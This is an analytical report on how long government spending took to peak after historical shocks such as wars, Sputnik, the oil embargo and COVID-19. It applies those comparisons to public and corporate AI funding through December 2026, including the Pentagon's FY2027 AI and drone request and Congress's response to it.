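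In constant dollars, the Pentagon's budget authority peaked 41 months after the barracks attack in Vietnam and 69 months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both lags fall between those of the fast and slow cases, so the divide between two years and seven comes partly from the choice of these four surges.

Ramey tested how well the four dates alone could predict growth in defense spending. The dates and the eight quarters after each one accounted for 26 percent of the quarter-to-quarter variation in that growth. When the model also included the size of each buildup, the figure rose to 57 percent.

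### How much spending people expected

To measure size more carefully, Ramey estimated how much extra government spending people came to expect in each quarter from 1939 to 2008. The estimates come mostly from Business Week and newspapers, because official forecasts often appeared late or understated the cost of military action. Each estimate is a present value, the sum of the extra spending expected in later years, discounted at the interest rate on government bonds. Many forecasts conflicted or were incomplete, so Ramey had to use a good deal of judgment.

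| Quarter | Main event | Newly expected spending (billions of dollars) | Share of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 1940 | Fall of France | 31.6 | 32% |
| October–December 1941 | Pearl Harbor | 97.0 | 75% |
| July–September 1950 | Korean War begins | 179.4 | 63% |
| October–December 1950 | China enters the war | 124.0 | 41% |
| October–December 1957 | Sputnik | 10.3 | 2.2% |
| April–June 1961 | Moon decision | 31.1 | 5.9% |
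| July–September 2001 | September attacks | 97.1 | 0.9% |
| January–March 2002 | First budget after the attacks | 296.3 | 2.9% |
| October–December 2007 | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continue | 739.3 | 5.2% |

Nearly all the news about Korean War spending came at the start. The last two quarters of 1950 account for 99 percent of the rise in expected spending between the invasion and the following March, and later revisions were mostly downward. After September 2001, the news kept coming for six years. Ramey's estimates from then until the end of 2007 add up to about $1.8 trillion, of which only 22 percent had arrived by March 2002. The last quarter of 2007 alone contributed 41 percent.

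The space program resembles the second pattern. The 1961 decision to go to the Moon added three times as much expected spending as the quarter when Sputnik was launched, even though the figure for that quarter also includes missiles and other weapons. This supports treating 1961 as a separate shock.

Only part of the estimate for late 1941 should count as a response to Pearl Harbor, because forecasts of defense spending were already rising steeply that autumn, while German submarines were sinking American ships in the Atlantic. On 25 October, six weeks before the attack, Business Week called American entry into a "shooting war" imminent.

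### Spending peaks six quarters after the news

Ramey then put the news series into a statistical model that predicts several economic variables from one another's recent values. On average, total government spending peaked six quarters after a piece of defense news and returned to normal after about four years. Economic output began to rise before government spending did.

Ramey's figure of six quarters is half the time that outlays took to peak after the invasion of South Korea, but it measures the response to a single piece of news. A surge usually contains several, each of which pushes the peak later. A fairer check is to count six quarters from the last large piece of news in each surge. For the Second World War, that news came in early 1943, so the predicted peak is the third quarter of 1944, the start of the fiscal year in which outlays did peak. For Korea, the predicted peak is the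 second quarter of 1952, just before the peak fiscal year began. For the surge after 2001, it is the second quarter of 2009, more than a year too early.

The six-quarter rule fails for the space program. Six quarters after the Moon decision was the end of 1962, but NASA's outlays didn't peak until the year to June 1966. An average taken mostly from wars probably understates how long spending takes to build up when engineers still have to design the technology.

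Two wars also dominate this average. Between 1947 and 2008, Ramey's news series explains 55 percent of the variation in the growth of defense spending. If the data begin in 1955, after Korea, it explains only 8 percent. Ramey concluded that the series provides little information about the later period. In another estimate, which gives equal weight to Korea, Vietnam and the buildup after the invasion of Afghanistan, defense purchases peak about two and a half years after the shock, at 36 percent above trend. A reasonable average for the time military spending takes to peak after a single shock is therefore between one and a half and two and a half years, but this estimate depends on a handful of events.

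### Why the news comes so far ahead of the money

Ramey repeatedly found long delays between a decision to spend and the spending. At the start of a large buildup of strategic weapons, the Pentagon took at least several months to decide which weapons it needed. It then had to choose its main contractors, and payments went out slowly as production advanced. Civilian programs can be even slower. Congress passed the interstate highway program in June 1956 but planned for the work to take 13 years.

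Well-informed people could often foresee the whole path of defense spending. By September 1950, Business Week had correctly predicted its rise through FY1954. In January 1981, the Office of Management and Budget predicted spending for FY1981 through FY1984 very accurately. Forecasts did much worse after 2001. The official forecast of February 2003 was too low, mainly because it assumed the United States would not invade Iraq. Private forecasters lowered their predictions that summer because the invasion had gone well.

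A surge can be slow for at least two reasons. After 2001, new decisions kept adding costs that earlier forecasts had missed. In the 1980s, the government planned several years of growth and largely carried out the plan. Both surges took a similar time to peak, but an observer could estimate the peak early only in a planned surge.

### Production delays

Part of the delay comes after the decision to spend. *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi, 2026) compiles a quarterly series of American military contracts from 1947 to 2019 and compares it with defense purchases in the national accounts, the statistics used to calculate GDP. Those accounts count an unfinished aircraft or missile as part of the manufacturer's inventory and record a government purchase only when the manufacturer delivers it.

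On average, contracts rose and fell about nine months before recorded purchases. Budget authority moved in the same fiscal year as contracts, and total defense spending followed about a year later. The delay between contracts and recorded purchases was longer in the surge after 2001. Contracts peaked in FY2008, and recorded purchases peaked about two years later.

Briganti and colleagues also estimated a simple model in which the government's recorded purchases in one year come partly from that year's contracts and partly from the previous year's:

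purchases this year = (1 − λ) × contracts this year + λ × contracts last year

A λ of 0 would mean no delay, and a λ of 1 would mean that every purchase came a year after its contract. The estimate for the full period was 0.87. If the model were exact, a one-time increase of $100 million in contracts would add $13 million to recorded purchases in the first year and $87 million in the second.

That estimate depends heavily on the Korean War. When Briganti and colleagues started their data in FY1956, after the war, λ fell to 0.57. They had no direct contract data before 1951, so they estimated contracts for the war's first months, partly from aircraft workers' hours. The model also assumes that the government records every purchase within two years, but since 2000 a typical dollar of procurement has belonged to a contract lasting four to five years.

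A delay of about a year still seems well supported, because it appears in both periods and matches the gap between peak budget authority and peak outlays in Korea. During Britain's rearmament, Winston Churchill told Parliament in December 1951 that he had never seen a munitions program keep up with its plans. But because the delay is similar in most surges, it can't explain why some peaked five or six years later than others.

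The study also suggests that a surge affects the economy sooner than the lag in outlays implies. After news of a defense buildup, most of the early rise in GDP appears as inventories, because contractors start work well before they deliver. The date of the contracts may therefore matter more than the date of peak outlays to a government that wants factories busy, though delivery dates matter most to one that needs finished weapons.

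### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

The four main cases are a biased sample because a large surge in spending followed each shock, so they can't show how often shocks lead to surges. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 was arguably as alarming as Sputnik, but it had little effect on the defense budget in the ten months before the Korean War.

Ramey and Shapiro's list only partly avoids this problem. They chose events by what forecasters expected the government to spend rather than what it later spent, but this method still excludes events that changed no forecasts.

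The effect on the lags is harder to predict, because choosing large surges probably favors major wars, which tend to produce short lags, but may also favor shocks that later events reinforced, which tend to produce long ones. The oil embargo of 1973, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 give some idea of how far the pattern holds. They aren't a random sample either, but they extend the comparison to a civilian technology, a disease and other countries' budgets.

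### The oil embargo of 1973

Federal energy research concentrated on nuclear power and fossil fuels until October 1973, when Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and fuel prices rose rapidly. Congress and the president spent the next four years reorganizing this research. They created the Federal Energy Administration in mid-1974 and an energy research agency in early 1975, then merged both into the Department of Energy, which began work in October 1977.

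Funding for energy research peaked in FY1979 in constant dollars, at about $8.6 billion in 2016 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018). In current dollars it peaked in FY1980, according to the same agency's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Those fiscal years ended 71 and 83 months after the 1973 oil embargo began. At its peak, energy research accounted for 0.5 percent of federal outlays and about 0.1 percent of GDP.

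The revolution in Iran in early 1979 raised oil prices again and is an obvious later trigger. It may help explain the current-dollar peak about 20 months later. It explains less of the constant-dollar peak in FY1979, because that fiscal year began in October 1978 and Congress had presumably voted most of the money by then.

Measuring to the peak year also makes the response look slower than it was. Energy research funding averaged about $7 billion a year from FY1975 to FY1980, in 2008 prices, as much as Apollo averaged over its fourteen years. So funding reached a high level within a few years of the embargo, and it stayed there until the crisis passed. By the late 1990s it had fallen to about $2 billion a year, in 2016 prices.

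Energy research had a much faster surge in 2009, for a different reason. Congress wanted to put money into the economy quickly to fight a recession, and energy research was one of many programs that could receive it. The stimulus law passed that February gave energy research $13 billion in a single year, about 50% more than the 1979 peak. Congress could therefore appropriate money for this kind of research faster than it did in the 1970s.

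### COVID-19 and Operation Warp Speed

The United States declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020. President Donald Trump signed a first emergency appropriation of $8.3 billion on 6 March. On 27 March, eight weeks after the declaration, he signed the CARES Act, the largest relief law of the pandemic, worth about $2.2 trillion, or about a tenth of GDP.

Payments peaked almost as fast. Federal outlays rose from $4.4 trillion in FY2019 to $6.6 trillion in FY2020 and peaked at $6.8 trillion in FY2021, which ended 20 months after the declaration. Most of the extra money went to households, businesses and state governments, so the government did not have to wait for anyone to build anything. A new $1.9 trillion relief law in March 2021 kept outlays high for another year.

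Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop and buy vaccines, is a closer parallel to a technology surge. The administration announced it in May 2020 with almost $10 billion, and its budget grew to about $18 billion by the end of the year. The government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before it knew which vaccines would work, and paid several companies to start manufacturing during their clinical trials. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than eleven months after the emergency declaration.

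The program was small compared with the relief laws, so it is weak evidence of how fast a whole budget can grow. But it shows that the government can fund a new technology in months if it acts as a guaranteed buyer and companies already have promising designs. Those designs came from years of research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines. Project BioShield also offered a guaranteed market, but it had no comparable starting point for its new anthrax vaccine in 2004.

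### European defense since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion special fund for the German armed forces, and parliament approved it that June. But Germany spent almost none of it in 2022, because the defense ministry still had to choose equipment and negotiate contracts.

Defense spending by the members of the European Union rose steadily instead of jumping:

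| Year | Defense spending by EU members (billions of euros) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 214 |
| 2022 | 240 |
| 2023 | 279 |
| 2024 | 343 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 381 |

This raised it from about 1.5 percent of GDP to about 2.1 percent. Germany's 2026 budget provides about €108 billion, including money from the special fund, up from about €86 billion in 2025. Germany's peak will therefore come in 2026 or later, a lag of at least 58 months. For the EU as a whole, the lag will be at least 46 months, counting to the end of 2025.

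Spending may not peak for many years. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on core defense by 2035. Doubts about American protection of Europe, which grew after Trump returned to office in January 2025, were a later trigger. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defense spending from its limit on government borrowing.

Some countries moved much faster than others. Poland, which borders Ukraine, raised its defense spending from a little over 2 percent of GDP in 2021 to more than 4 percent in 2024. Spain, at the other end of the continent, was still well below 2 percent that year.

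### Five explanations and seven cases

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research on three criteria besides funding: how serious a threat people perceived, how clear the goal was, and who would be the customer for the technology. The table below applies similar criteria to all seven cases and adds open war, plans and capacity, and later triggers. The judgments are rough, and several could reasonably be reversed.

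| Case | Lag to peak appropriations | Own forces at war | Single clear goal | State as customer | Plans and capacity in place | Later triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | 7 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Korea | 16 months | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sputnik | 83 months | No | From 1961 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| September 2001 | 84 or 108 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
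| Oil embargo | 71 or 83 months | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| COVID-19 | 2 months | No | For vaccines | For vaccines | Partly | Yes |
| Ukraine (EU members) | At least 46 months | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Open war could explain why spending peaked quickly after 1941 and 1950, but it explains the other cases poorly. American forces were fighting in Afghanistan within a month of the September 2001 attacks, yet that surge took the longest to peak. The fastest response was to a pandemic rather than a war.

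Perceived threat better explains how quickly spending peaked. Pearl Harbor, the invasion of South Korea and the pandemic all did immediate harm, and few politicians disputed the need for money. Sputnik and the oil embargo pointed to dangers that were less certain or further off. President Jimmy Carter called the energy problem the "moral equivalent of war", but the Congressional Research Service describes the threat as largely economic. The contrast between Poland and Spain also fits this explanation.

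Perceived threat predicts when the first emergency money was approved much better than it predicts when spending peaked. The attacks of September 2001 were as immediate a threat as any of the others, and Congress voted money in three days. The reasoning can also be circular, because historians often judge how threatened a country felt partly by how much it spent.

A clear goal seems to limit how long spending keeps growing, but it did not by itself make a surge fast. Kennedy's goal was as clear as any in the seven cases, yet NASA's appropriations took more than three years from his request to peak. The goal did limit NASA's spending growth once the work neared completion. Energy research had at least three goals that sometimes conflicted: a wider range of energy sources, products that could compete in the market and less environmental damage. None of them had a natural stopping point, and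 funding fell when oil became cheap.

The state was the main customer in both the fastest and the slowest military surges, so who the customer was can't explain why one peaked sooner than the other. It may matter more for what the money achieves. The government could use an atomic bomb or a Moon rocket whatever it cost, while a new fuel had to compete with oil. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that private companies considered too risky, but it closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withheld its support.

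Plans and capacity help explain how soon a government can use its first large appropriations. The United States had been building arms factories for eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, and in 1950 it had veterans, stored equipment and NSC-68's arguments for a buildup. Germany in 2022 had money but few contracts ready to sign. But capacity doesn't explain the late peak after 2001, because the Pentagon was much better prepared to spend then than it had been in 1950.

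Later triggers account for more of the difference in lags than anything else in the table. If we count from those triggers instead of the original events, the longest lag to peak appropriations falls from about fifteen times Pearl Harbor's to about six times.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because a later starting point always gives a shorter lag, and in hindsight it is easy to find an important event shortly before almost any peak. Ramey's estimates partly guard against this because they are based on what people expected at the time. They confirm that people did not expect most of the spending after 2001 until years after the attacks. But the estimates don't always match the triggers that historians choose. The largest, for late 2007, came nine months after the announcement of the troop increase in Iraq.

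Larger surges generally peaked sooner, a pattern that none of the five explanations covers. The CARES Act was worth about 10 percent of GDP, and defense spending rose by 36 percentage points of GDP in the Second World War and by 9 in the Korean War. In the slow cases the rise was less than 2 points. A government can't raise spending by several percent of GDP a year for long before it runs into limits on taxes, borrowing or industry, while a small program can keep growing for a decade without reaching them. But small programs can also peak quickly. The Manhattan Project never took more than about 0.4 percent of GDP, and its spending probably peaked about two and a half years after Roosevelt's tentative approval.

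### What seven cases cannot separate

Seven cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when several of them usually occur together. Both of the fast military surges combined open war with earlier preparation. None of the seven cases involved a major war that surprised a government with no plans, trained people or factories to draw on, so we can't say how much of the speed came from the war itself.

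The effects of a clear goal and a state customer are just as hard to separate. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the vaccine program had both, and energy research had neither. Korea, the wars after 2001 and European rearmament had a state customer but no single goal, and their lags range from 16 to 108 months. No case has a clear goal and a private customer, which would be the most useful comparison for civilian technology.

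An open-ended goal may also lead to later triggers for spending, as the campaign against terrorism may have led to the invasion of Iraq. If it did, measuring the time to peak spending from the invasion instead of from September 2001 leaves out part of the delay that the open-ended goal caused.

Six of the seven cases are also American, so they share a Congress with unusual control over spending and a government that can borrow cheaply. Europe's slower response might be due to a weaker sense of threat, smaller arms industries, stricter limits on borrowing or the need for each country to decide separately.

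Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these difficulties. After 2001 the same government was the customer for both mine-resistant vehicles and a new anthrax vaccine, each for a specific purpose. Only the vehicle program, whose manufacturers were ready, could spend its money quickly. This contrast is better evidence that existing capacity matters than any comparison between the seven surges.

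## Government money for AI from 2025 to December 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI computing, drones and related work in a single fiscal year. By 7 December Congress had appropriated none of it. Commentators have called more than one event since January 2025 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, but none led Congress to raise AI spending the way it raised defense spending after Pearl Harbor or the invasion of South Korea. Companies have provided far more of the new money for AI than the federal government has.

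### Events that people have compared to Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in mathematics and programming, although American export controls limited the company's access to advanced chips. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

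The US government responded to DeepSeek's R1 model with little public money. Stargate, the best-known American announcement of those days, was a private plan led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. They announced it the day after R1 came out, too soon to be a response. The reconciliation act of July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million for scientific AI models and the military's Cyber Command $250 million for AI work. Even if DeepSeek prompted both items, they came to only $400 million. Eisenhower's supplemental request after Sputnik was a little over 3 percent of the Pentagon's yearly spending. The same share in 2025 would have been more than $25 billion.

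The comparison came up again in July 2025, when some observers called the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K2 "another DeepSeek moment", though it caused much less alarm than DeepSeek had.

A more serious candidate was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

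Mythos was a different kind of shock to Congress from Sputnik because an American company had built it. Sputnik and R1 alarmed Americans by suggesting that a rival had caught up or pulled ahead. Mythos gave no sign that the United States was losing a race, but it pointed to a danger for anyone who relied on vulnerable software, including the government.

The Pentagon published its large AI request in the same month, but Mythos can't have prompted it. President Trump had already called for a $1.5 trillion defense budget in January, and the services need months to prepare their requests. Only one of the AI programs in the request, a $500 million item, mentions cyber operations, though the Pentagon has classified the details of another $2.4 billion.

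### The Pentagon's request for FY2027

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published under the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, divides the money as follows:

| Program | Part | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing | Equipment bought through the Defense Secretary's office | 29.5 |
| AI computing | Operations at the Defense Information Systems Agency | 12.3 |
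| AI computing | Equipment for the same agency | 4.2 |
| Drones and autonomy | Buying drones and other uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Drones and autonomy | Defenses against drones | 14.4 |
| Drones and autonomy | Logistics in contested areas | 13.5 |
| Drones and autonomy | Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Drones and autonomy | Operators, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |
| Other AI work | Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 |
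| Other AI work | Projects to speed up the use of AI across the department | 0.5 |
| Total | | 102.5 |

(Rounding makes the parts differ slightly from the total.)

How much of this counts as AI depends on the definition. The $53.6 billion for drones and autonomy includes storage sites, interceptors and training, and only the $4.5 billion for collaborative software is plainly AI. Adding that $4.5 billion to the computing program and the other AI work gives $53.4 billion, about half of the total.

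The computing program would replace scattered groups of chips with a shared, government-owned system. The department describes the current arrangement as inefficient and too expensive to sustain. The program's largest part, which officials call the AI Arsenal, would pay for secure data centers at several sites and a first set of AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The plan also includes regional computing centers near military commands, small portable units for troops and some facilities that contractors would own and run.

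Officials did not present the request as a response to any single shock. One told DefenseScoop that the computing plan followed from the White House's AI Action Plan, a strategy published in July 2025. The department attributed the drone program to lessons from recent conflicts.

Relative to the economy, the request was smaller than the historical technology surges. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts a defense budget of $1.07 trillion at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. The request's share is then:

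102.5 / 33,300 = 0.3% of GDP

NASA reached 0.8 percent and the Manhattan Project about 0.4 percent. Both figures are for a single year's outlays, while the Pentagon would have spread its $102.5 billion over several years, so the gap in annual spending would be wider.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Nearly all the drone money was for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones. Its budget would have grown from $225.9 million in FY2026 to $54.6 billion in FY2027, about 240 times as much. None of the historical surges multiplied a program's budget so much in a year. NASA's appropriations, for example, roughly doubled in each of the two years after Gagarin's flight.

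That comparison exaggerates how fast drone spending would have grown, because the military services also buy drones. The Pentagon's FY2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department. Still, a group that had managed about $0.2 billion would have had to sign contracts for more than 200 times as much.

Only $1 billion of the group's request was in the regular budget, and the other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department chose reconciliation because it gave more freedom over when to commit the money, suited one-time increases, and was useful for technology that was changing quickly. But Breaking Defense noted at the time that the chances of another reconciliation bill were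 poor, because Democrats could win a chamber of Congress in November.

### Why one budget table shows only $4.2 billion for AI computing

Some coverage put the computing program at $4.2 billion, less than a tenth of its real size. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* took that figure from the Pentagon's procurement table and treated it as the whole program.

The table lists purchases by budget line, and only one line has the program's name, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure". That line covers equipment for the Defense Information Systems Agency. The same table lists the $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal under the general heading "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense), together with $1.0 billion for an unrelated investment fund. The remaining $12.3 billion pays for operations, so it does not appear in a procurement table.

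Adding up the three lines gives the full request:

4.2 + 29.5 + 12.3 = $46.0 billion

Later spending could be hard to track for the same reason. If Congress funded AI computing through general budget lines like these, the published tables might not show it separately.

### The House bill and the doubts in June

In May the House Armed Services Committee released a policy bill that left out the $350 billion reconciliation request, as MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reported. The House spending bill, released in June, also covered only the regular budget. It gave the autonomy group $1 billion and a separate counter-drone task force $1.4 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026).

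The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill in a 34 to 27 party-line vote on 24 June. The Republican-controlled committee called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk.

Senior Republican senators had similar doubts. At a hearing that month, Mitch McConnell, who chaired the defense spending subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude there will not be another reconciliation bill". Susan Collins, who chaired the full committee, warned that the Pentagon was taking a "terrible risk". Trump first publicly demanded the $350 billion the next day (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*).

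In July the House voted by a margin of two to adopt a budget resolution, the first step toward a reconciliation bill. The resolution allowed for $60 billion for defense, less than the Pentagon wanted for AI and drones alone. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the midterm elections in November.

In the summer of 2026, Republicans still managed to use reconciliation to provide nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement, according to Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*. The defense package, however, failed to advance because Republicans disagreed about its size, its effect on the national debt and whether the money belonged in the regular budget.

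### The Senate draft of November

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own defense bill, which moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists an extra $3 billion for the autonomy group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would receive $4 billion, about 18 times its FY2026 budget but only 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested.

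AI computing was not among the committee's main priorities. The summary lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and the $3 billion for the autonomy group:

40.6 + 9.4 + 5.7 + 3.0 = $58.7 billion

If all of these count toward the $69 billion, about $10 billion remained for everything else in the reconciliation request. Even if all of that went to AI computing, it would have covered only about a fifth of the $46.0 billion requested. This estimate is rough because some of the munitions money may already have been in the regular request.

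The committee's bill totaled $1.07 trillion, almost exactly the size of the regular budget request. The committee added $92 billion for its priorities, so it must have cut about as much from other parts of the request. Some of the cuts came from shipbuilding. The Senate draft had $42 billion for ships, compared with $56.7 billion in the House bill, partly because the Senate would pay for several ships in installments instead of approving their whole cost at once.

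The committee also argued against one-time money. It said that companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, and that a single large payment gives them little reason to do so. It added that a stopgap budget does not extend reconciliation money. It also said that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only 50 percent of the act's defense money.

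That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the White House budget office did not release its allotment of the money until February 2026. But the committee's general point applies to AI computing. A data center needs electricity and staff every year, and its chips go out of date, so if the Pentagon built one with a one-time payment, it would need regular funding soon after the center opened.

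### From the midterms to 7 December

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterms, starting in January 2027. Republicans had until then to use reconciliation, which helps only the party with a majority. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the package "IMMEDIATELY". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that week that $350 billion was the minimum (Rainey 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*).

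Senate Republican leaders promised to try but did not know whether they had the votes. Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question", CBS News reported in *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. They could lose only three Republican votes. Rand Paul had vowed to vote no, Josh Hawley did not support it, and McConnell, Collins and Lisa Murkowski had expressed doubts earlier in the year.

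The package also met resistance in the House, where members told Santaliz that it would not pass unless spending cuts paid for it. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He added that any smaller bill would have to deal with the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

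Congress had not finished the regular spending bills by the end of November. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, and senators expected another to extend funding into February or March, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House had asked Congress to attach extra money for defense, Golden Dome and other priorities.

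A stopgap law normally holds programs at their existing funding level. That level is $225.9 million a year for the autonomy group and zero for the computing program, because Congress had never funded it.

Trump repeated his call for a $1.5 trillion defense budget at a conference in California on the first weekend of December. Officials there were already discussing a smaller increase to replace munitions, and Hurst said $45 billion was needed, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. That is almost as much as the Pentagon had requested for AI computing.

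As of 7 December, Congress had not agreed on the stopgap. The Senate was preparing a large package to fund the government into early 2027, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). More than seven months after the Pentagon published its request, Congress had enacted neither the reconciliation package nor a regular FY2027 defense appropriation.

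The war with Iran shaped Congress's choices that year more than AI did. The military needed to replace the munitions it had used up in the fighting, and both chambers gave this priority in their drafts. No comparable event made government-owned AI computing seem urgent.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest civilian program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the program, to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train AI models and use them to plan and run experiments.

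Commitments to the mission had passed $5 billion by July 2026. That is about as much as Congress gave NASA in NASA's peak year, before adjusting for inflation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NASA's was new budget authority for a single year, while a commitment can draw on money already in an agency's budget, cover several years or depend on later appropriations.

The executive order couldn't appropriate money, and it made the work subject to funding from Congress. Congress had approved at least part of the early funding before the mission began. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, including money for a shared platform called the American Science Cloud. Congress had provided for that platform in the July reconciliation act, as part of $150 million for scientific AI models.

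The mission also relies on companies. By the end of 2025, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed agreements to take part. In a separate partnership announced that October, the department and the chipmaker AMD planned two supercomputers with about $1 billion of combined public and private money. The $5 billion is therefore evidence that the government made AI for science a priority, but most of it may not be additional public spending.

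### China, the European Union and South Korea

China publishes no total for its public spending on AI, and much of the money passes through state investment funds and local governments. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese investment in AI equipment and buildings would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion). It expected the government to provide up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion). This forecast could be wrong by a wide margin, but if it is roughly right, China's government invested more in 2025 than the Pentagon requested for AI computing in 2027.

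China's best-documented commitments are smaller or slower. A national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) began in January 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1, so it was not a reaction to R1's success. In March the government announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years for AI and several other technologies.

The European Union made its main announcement in February 2025, three weeks after R1. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the other €50 billion was to come from public money. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centers, or "gigafactories".

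The Commission unveiled InvestAI at a Paris summit that had been scheduled for months, so the plan may not have been a response to DeepSeek, despite the timing. The Commission said the EU's first contributions would come from existing programs for research, digital technology and investment. Before the plan, the EU was spending about €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programs.

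South Korea is the clearest example of a government raising its AI budget quickly. In August 2025 its government proposed spending about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) on AI in 2026, three times the 3.3 trillion won budgeted for 2025. Parliament passed the budget in December, less than four months after the proposal, and kept nearly all of the AI money.

That sum is almost 0.4 percent of South Korea's GDP. The Pentagon's whole request would have been a smaller share of US GDP, but the Korean figure uses a broad definition that includes AI in factories, robots and training for workers. No obvious shock caused the increase. President Lee Jae-myung had campaigned on making the country one of the top three in AI, and his party held a majority in parliament when he took office in June 2025.

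### What companies invest

Public budgets for AI are small next to what the largest technology companies spend. At the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta published forecasts of their capital spending for the year:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About 200 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 |
| Total | 490 to 520 |

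The Pentagon's $46.0 billion for AI computing is about 9 percent of that total, or less than five weeks of the three companies' forecast spending. Microsoft, which gave no forecast for the calendar year, was also spending more than $30 billion a quarter.

The totals include spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing around the world, but the companies attributed most of the recent growth to AI. Alphabet planned to spend about twice its 2025 total of $91 billion, and its management could approve the increase without a vote in Congress.

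Small public budgets for AI are a poor measure of how much the country as a whole is investing, because private companies already own far more computing power than the Pentagon was asking to buy. In the space race, the government paid for nearly everything, and no private company was building its own Moon rocket.

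## How quickly a government could fund AI after a decisive result

The surges that followed Pearl Harbor, the invasion of South Korea, Sputnik and the attacks of September 2001 suggest a simple argument about AI:

1. Major shocks have moved governments to raise spending very quickly.
2. A decisive AI result would be a shock of that kind.
3. Public money for AI would therefore peak after a lag similar to the historical ones.

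A decisive result here means one that convinces most officials AI will soon determine which countries are richest or strongest. It might be a system that can do a large share of office work, or one that can break into almost any military network.

### Opportunity or threat

The four cases show that governments can respond quickly to a shock, but not that they usually do, because they include no shock after which spending failed to rise. The time to peak appropriations also ranged from 7 months to 108, which gives little basis for predicting how long AI funding would take to peak.

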